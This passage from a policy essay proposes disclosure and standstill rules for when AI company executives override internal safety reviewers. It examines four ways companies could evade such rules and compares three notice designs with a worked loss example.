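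Deterrence therefore depends largely on the penalty. If skipping the standstill is worth $20 million to the developer and the chance of detection is 58%, a fine has to exceed about $35 million to make concealment unprofitable. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too low. Delays may deter developers better than fines. A developer that launched without notice could have to stop accepting new customers until the overseer had had its five days' notice, and hold its next launch until an outside reviewer had checked its files. Homewood and colleagues discuss a similar sanction, in which a company delays certain launches until it complies in key areas, and warn that it may tempt the company to rush its fixes.

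### Four ways round the rule

An executive can avoid overriding a "no" by persuading the reviewers to change it to a "yes", as Thiokol's managers did with their engineering chief the night before the Challenger launch. Schuett expects similar pressure at AI companies, because pausing is so expensive that the people involved have strong incentives to find the safeguards adequate. The rule could counter this by requiring reviewers to file their first written recommendation in a log that nobody can edit, with a copy to internal audit. The duty to give notice would then apply whenever a "no" became a "yes" without a new test result, a repair or a narrower launch to explain the change.

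Reviewers can also be pressured before they have written anything. A right like the NRC's non-concurrence would help a little, since one reviewer could put an objection in the file even after the rest of the panel had yielded.

A company can also avoid disclosure by having its reviewers make no recommendation. They might give the executive a list of test results and discuss the rest in a meeting. Anthropic's current policy has no step at which staff formally recommend for or against a deployment, though nothing suggests that the company designed it to avoid disclosure. The rule could require a signed form before every launch, with four possible answers: launch, launch on stated conditions, do not launch, or unable to judge in the time allowed. A company would have to give notice if it launched without a form or after either of the last two answers. The rule would then also cover bypassed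 and rushed reviews. Some reviewers might choose "unable to judge" too often to protect themselves, but a board that received ten such forms in a row would at least learn that its reviewers needed more time.

Changing the standard is harder to prevent, because companies often have good reasons to do it. Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, and its public explanation was at least arguable. The rule could require reviewers to judge each model by both the current standard and the one in force 60 days before launch. If the model passed only the current standard, the developer would have to give notice as if it had overridden the reviewers. A company with a good reason for the change would then only have to write a short explanation and give five days' notice. A developer could still relax the standard 61 days before launch, so developers should also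 publish a log of changes and the reasons for them.

Finally, a developer can call a wide release a preview. Google's leaders approved Bard as a "limited experimental launch" and then opened it to the public. The rule should ignore the name and count how many people outside the company can use the model. If reviewers approved a preview for 300 people, for instance, expanding it to more than ten times that number could count as a new launch and need a new recommendation. The rule must always compare the new number with the last one the reviewers approved. Otherwise a company could go from 300 users to 2,700 and then to 24,300 without growing tenfold in one step. Publishing the weights should always count as a new launch, since the developer can no longer limit the number of users.

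A developer determined to deceive could get around all four remedies by keeping its disputes out of writing. But every reviewer who objected would have to cooperate, and any of them could tell the board, an auditor or the authorities.

### Three designs on the same timeline

In the invented timeline, an executive rejects the reviewers' advice on day -7 and the model launches on day 0. The table adds a one-day limit for sending any advance notice.

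| Design | Overseer hears | Public hears | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice before launch | Day -6 | Day -6 | Day 0 |
| Private notice and a five-day standstill, then publication | Day -6 | Day +30 | Day 0, or day +9 if the overseer extends the standstill |
| Publication after launch only | Day +30 | Day +30 | Day 0 |

Public notice before launch protects the most people. Customers can wait, outside researchers can ask for evidence, and the company has to defend its decision while it can still change it. Early notice is most valuable where no overseer can stop a launch, because publicity may then be the only restraint. It also has the most serious drawbacks, because it alerts attackers and invites lobbying while the decision is still open. The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that reviewers who expected publication would conform more in discussion. If most overrides proved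 harmless, the public might also start to ignore the warnings.

Private notice with a standstill gives the overseer a chance to act before any harm occurs, and in this timeline a routine case causes no delay. The protection depends on how good the overseer is, and users do not know that the reviewers objected until day +30. But even a mediocre overseer can be worth having. Suppose the reviewers are right in two of ten overrides, as in the earlier comparison, and each launch that the overseer delays unnecessarily adds a loss of 1 unit. The overseer extends the standstill for both bad launches and two good ones, but then stops only one of the bad ones. The three extensions that achieve nothing add a loss of 3 units. The bad launch that goes ahead adds another 3 if it is easy to reverse, or 15 if it is hard to reverse, for a total loss of 6 or 18 units.

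On the same assumptions, publication after launch loses 6 units when launches are easy to reverse, the same as private notice, and 30 when they are hard to reverse, which is much worse than private notice. It causes no delay and gives the public a dated record for judging the next launch, but it can't prevent any harm from the current launch before day +30.
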